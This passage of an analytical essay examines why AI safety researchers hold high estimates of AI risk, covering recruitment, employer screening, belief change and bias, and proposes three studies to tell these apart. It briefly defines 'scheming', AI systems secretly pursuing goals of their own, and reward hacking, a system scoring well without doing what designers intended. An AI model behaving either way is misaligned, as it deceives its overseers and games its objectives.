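A funder that pays for newcomers' courses and fellowships can sustain a viewpoint even if reputation has little effect. The community has also survived the loss of a major donor. Ahmed and colleagues write that the FTX Future Fund, tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, paid for many projects in 2022 and closed when the exchange went bankrupt.

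But the field has grown so fast that its founders are now a small minority. 80,000 Hours counts more than 1,000 full-time workers in 2025, and even if everyone who worked in the field in 2017 had stayed, they would make up only about one in thirty of that total. A change in who enters AI safety would therefore show within a few years, whereas a change among new professors takes a generation to show because universities replace their faculty over decades.

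Newcomers from different backgrounds may still learn the same ideas. According to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses with a staff of seven, has reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom now work full time in the field. That would be most of a field of just over 1,000, though the two counts probably use different dates or definitions. A widely shared syllabus could give a former civil servant and a former software engineer the same starting assumptions.

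Some leaders have tried to recruit more widely. In the *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, leaders in effective altruism strongly agreed that AI safety should include many people from outside their movement, and that most outreach should avoid presenting effective altruism's ideas. The Inquirer reports that the campaign group ControlAI sponsored an episode of the science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views.

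It is harder to tell how far the field has broadened. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) say that AI safety has taken in more perspectives since scholars criticised its ideological homogeneity. The 93 AI safety and ethics researchers they surveyed had an average of 4.4 years' experience, and about 71 percent worked in academia. But they recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together, so their sample can't show how much AI safety alone has changed.

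More varied backgrounds also needn't mean more varied beliefs, since a civil servant with no ties to effective altruism may join the field because they are as worried as its founders. Researchers could ask each year's entrants to estimate the risk from AI, using the same wording every time, and compare the answers with those of AI researchers surveyed that year. If the gap narrows as the field grows, newcomers are diluting the founders' views. If the gap stays the same while fewer entrants come from effective altruism, the work attracts worried people regardless of who recruits them.

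### What employers may ask

In audits, graduate directors and college administrators treated first inquiries from liberals and conservatives about equally. We can't assume that AI safety employers would treat worried and unworried applicants equally, because universities profess political neutrality, while a safety organisation can openly ask applicants to care about its mission.

In a 2026 recruitment post, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team put "mission alignment" first in its list of what it especially wants. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.) The team describes its members as "bought into" the idea that AGI might come soon and could pose existential risks, though they disagree about the details and the best plan. It asks applicants without relevant experience to explain why they want to move into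 this work. The non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) uses milder language, of a kind almost any charity might use, inviting people who are "motivated to advance our mission".

BlueDot Impact spoke to more than ten hiring managers for *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers wanted people who could explain why AI risk matters to them, and whose career choices ideally reflected that. BlueDot says this is because these employers have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries of big technology companies. Such a manager might reject a capable scientist who thinks the danger is close to zero and wants to test that view. That would be exclusion, even if the employer had a sensible reason for it.

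However, people can care about the mission without thinking catastrophe is likely. Someone who puts the chance at 2 percent may consider that ample reason to spend a career on the problem, and Google DeepMind's post sets no minimum estimate. Employers who select for motivation may therefore turn away people who think the danger is negligible without favouring an applicant who says 50 percent over one who says 5. Such selection could explain why nobody in the survey of field leaders gave less than 5 percent, but so could self-selection.

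Employers can also select for beliefs without asking about them. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a research team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows than "a random person from the internet". If his acquaintances mostly share his views, the people he hires will too.

Open screening also gives applicants a reason to exaggerate their concern about AI risk. Conservative professors protect themselves by keeping quiet, but an AI safety applicant with doubts may need to express concern to get the job. If many applicants do this and keep it up among colleagues, the field will look more united than it is.

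### Change after entry when the evidence keeps moving

Among professors and among Americans who changed jobs, selection seemed to matter much more than change after entry. We don't know whether that holds for AI safety, because the available surveys don't follow people from before they joined. There is reason to expect larger changes in AI safety, because estimates of risk depend partly on how fast AI improves and how well safety methods work, and researchers keep learning more about both. Many people, by contrast, keep the same party loyalty for decades, and few events can prove it wrong. As language models improved, one researcher whose career Bergal describes became more convinced that the problem was urgent.

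People outside the field see much of the same news, so a rise among its members doesn't show that the job caused it. A study needs a comparison group:

**effect of joining = change among entrants − change among similar people who did not enter**

Suppose, with invented numbers, that entrants' average estimate rises from 30 to 38 percent while the comparison group's rises from 12 to 18. Entrants rise by eight points and the comparison group by six, but entrants' odds multiply by about 1.4 and the comparison group's by about 1.6, so the comparison group has moved further in odds. Odds are the better measure here because people who agree on the strength of a piece of evidence should multiply their odds by the same factor, wherever they started.

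It is also hard to say when someone enters the field. Of the eight people whose careers Bergal describes, two had thought since high school or earlier about how advanced AI might turn out. A third became interested by arguing with friends in Oxford's effective altruism group, and a fourth left a workshop convinced that AI safety was important. A study that began with their first jobs would count all four as already committed, while one that began when they first met people in the field would show that the last two changed their minds after that contact.

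Colleagues could also influence one another. Transformer describes researchers who share offices, homes and relationships, and warns that people in such a bubble may mistake groupthink for truth. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a similar warning from Ahmed and colleagues' work and proposes that researchers publish their evidence in forms outsiders can check.

Conformity would pull people toward the average of their own workplace, so newcomers with unusually high estimates would tend to lower them, whereas strong new evidence would move people in different workplaces in the same direction. Extreme answers also tend to become less extreme when researchers repeat a question, which is another reason to survey people who didn't enter the field.

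### A reason to join that is also a conclusion

The comparison with professors is weakest when people's beliefs are also the subject of their work, as in the philosophy of religion. A high estimate of AI risk is both a reason to join AI safety and a possible conclusion of its research, whereas a chemist's politics have little to do with chemistry.

Some definitions of AI safety presuppose concern about AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), observe that people often define the field as mainly or only about catastrophic harms from future systems. They reject any sharp boundary between catastrophic and other harms. Even on a broader definition, they note, researchers in the field largely study how to prevent some outcome and take for granted that it is harmful. Someone who doubts that the outcome is likely can still contribute, but has less reason to choose the field.

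This creates a risk of bias that a chemist's party loyalty doesn't. Transformer quotes a paper that compares research on "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own, with studies from 50 years ago of apes' language abilities. According to the paper, worried researchers may read too much into signs of "rogue" behaviour, especially as a small, close-knit group writes most of the papers. Commercial pressure can create the opposite bias. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides.

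How much researchers' prior commitments matter depends on the kind of work. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field from philosophical arguments about extinction to a technical agenda of five problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. An engineer can measure whether a new training method reduces reward hacking, whatever they think about extinction. Prior commitments are more worrying when researchers interpret ambiguous behaviour, and most worrying when they estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

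Defenders of AI safety can point to medicine and climate science. Many cancer researchers chose their work because they think cancer is a serious problem, and many climate scientists were probably worried about warming before they entered the field. These prior beliefs aren't evidence that cancer is harmless or that the planet isn't warming. Almost any field devoted to a danger will attract people who believe the danger is real, so AI safety would attract them too if the danger from AI were real.

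This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses AI safety because of who joins. But a sincere wish to cure disease didn't stop doctors from bleeding their patients for centuries. The field's agreement also deserves less weight than agreement in medicine or climate science, which have better ways to catch their mistakes. Doctors can compare death rates in treated and untreated patients, and climate scientists can check forecasts against measured temperatures. AI safety researchers can test what current systems do and whether a safeguard works, but these tests give only indirect evidence about the chance of extinction. Outsiders should give the field's test results more weight than its average risk estimate.

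### Three studies that would help

Researchers would need new data to separate these explanations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of publications on hiring in the field up to April 2026, found many gaps and often only outdated or unreliable sources.

A panel study would survey students in their first weeks at university, before most of them choose a career or join a campus group. It would ask for their risk estimates, their interests and what they think AI safety researchers are like, then repeat the questions every year. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* covered career plans and extinction risk, and *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (2025) asked engineering students for their p(doom) and found them polarised. These surveys show that students will answer such questions and that their views vary enough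 to be worth following.

If one student in 200 later enters AI safety, a panel of 20,000 will contain only 100 entrants. To enlarge the sample, researchers could add fellowship applicants and compare those who narrowly win a place with those who narrowly miss one. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026. If individual changes in risk estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, 250 people in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point effect. But applicants have already chosen to pursue a fellowship, so this comparison can't replace the student panel.

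A second study would adapt the correspondence audit to hiring. Each application would have the same CV and reasons for wanting the job, but would state a risk estimate of 1, 10 or 50 percent. Sending the applications secretly would be hard, because distinguishing an interview rate of 50 percent from one of 40 percent takes nearly 400 applications for each version, and the field has few employers, many of whom would notice a candidate nobody knows. Instead, hiring managers could agree to rate fictitious applications without knowing which detail varied. Some might guess the detail and hide their bias, so finding bias would be more convincing than finding none. Managers of ordinary machine-learning teams should rate the same applications, since they may prefer the applicant who says 1 percent.

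The third study would follow up people who left AI safety. Researchers would start with everyone who took part in certain training programmes in, say, 2022, and ask those who had left why they did so, and what their estimates were then and are now. They would need to separate people who left the field from those who only changed employer. Many former members of Google DeepMind's team, for example, still work on safety at Anthropic, OpenAI or the UK's AI Security Institute. Some leavers will misremember how worried they used to be, so their original application essays would be a useful check, even though applicants had an incentive to exaggerate.

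More than one of the explanations in the table could be right.

| Explanation | Student panel | Matched applications | Follow-up of leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection | Future entrants give higher estimates than similar classmates before any contact with the field | Estimate makes no difference to ratings | People who stop worrying choose other work, without pressure to go |
| Exclusion | Less worried students apply too, but win fewer posts than equally qualified worried ones | Low estimates get lower ratings | Sceptics report hostility, lost funding or blocked promotion |
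| Change after entry, through colleagues | Entrants start close to similar classmates, then move toward their workplace's average | Estimate makes no difference to ratings | Estimates drift back toward those of outsiders after people leave |
| Change after entry, through evidence | Entrants start close to similar classmates, then move the same way in different workplaces as results appear | Estimate makes no difference to ratings | Leavers keep the estimates they reached unless new evidence appears |
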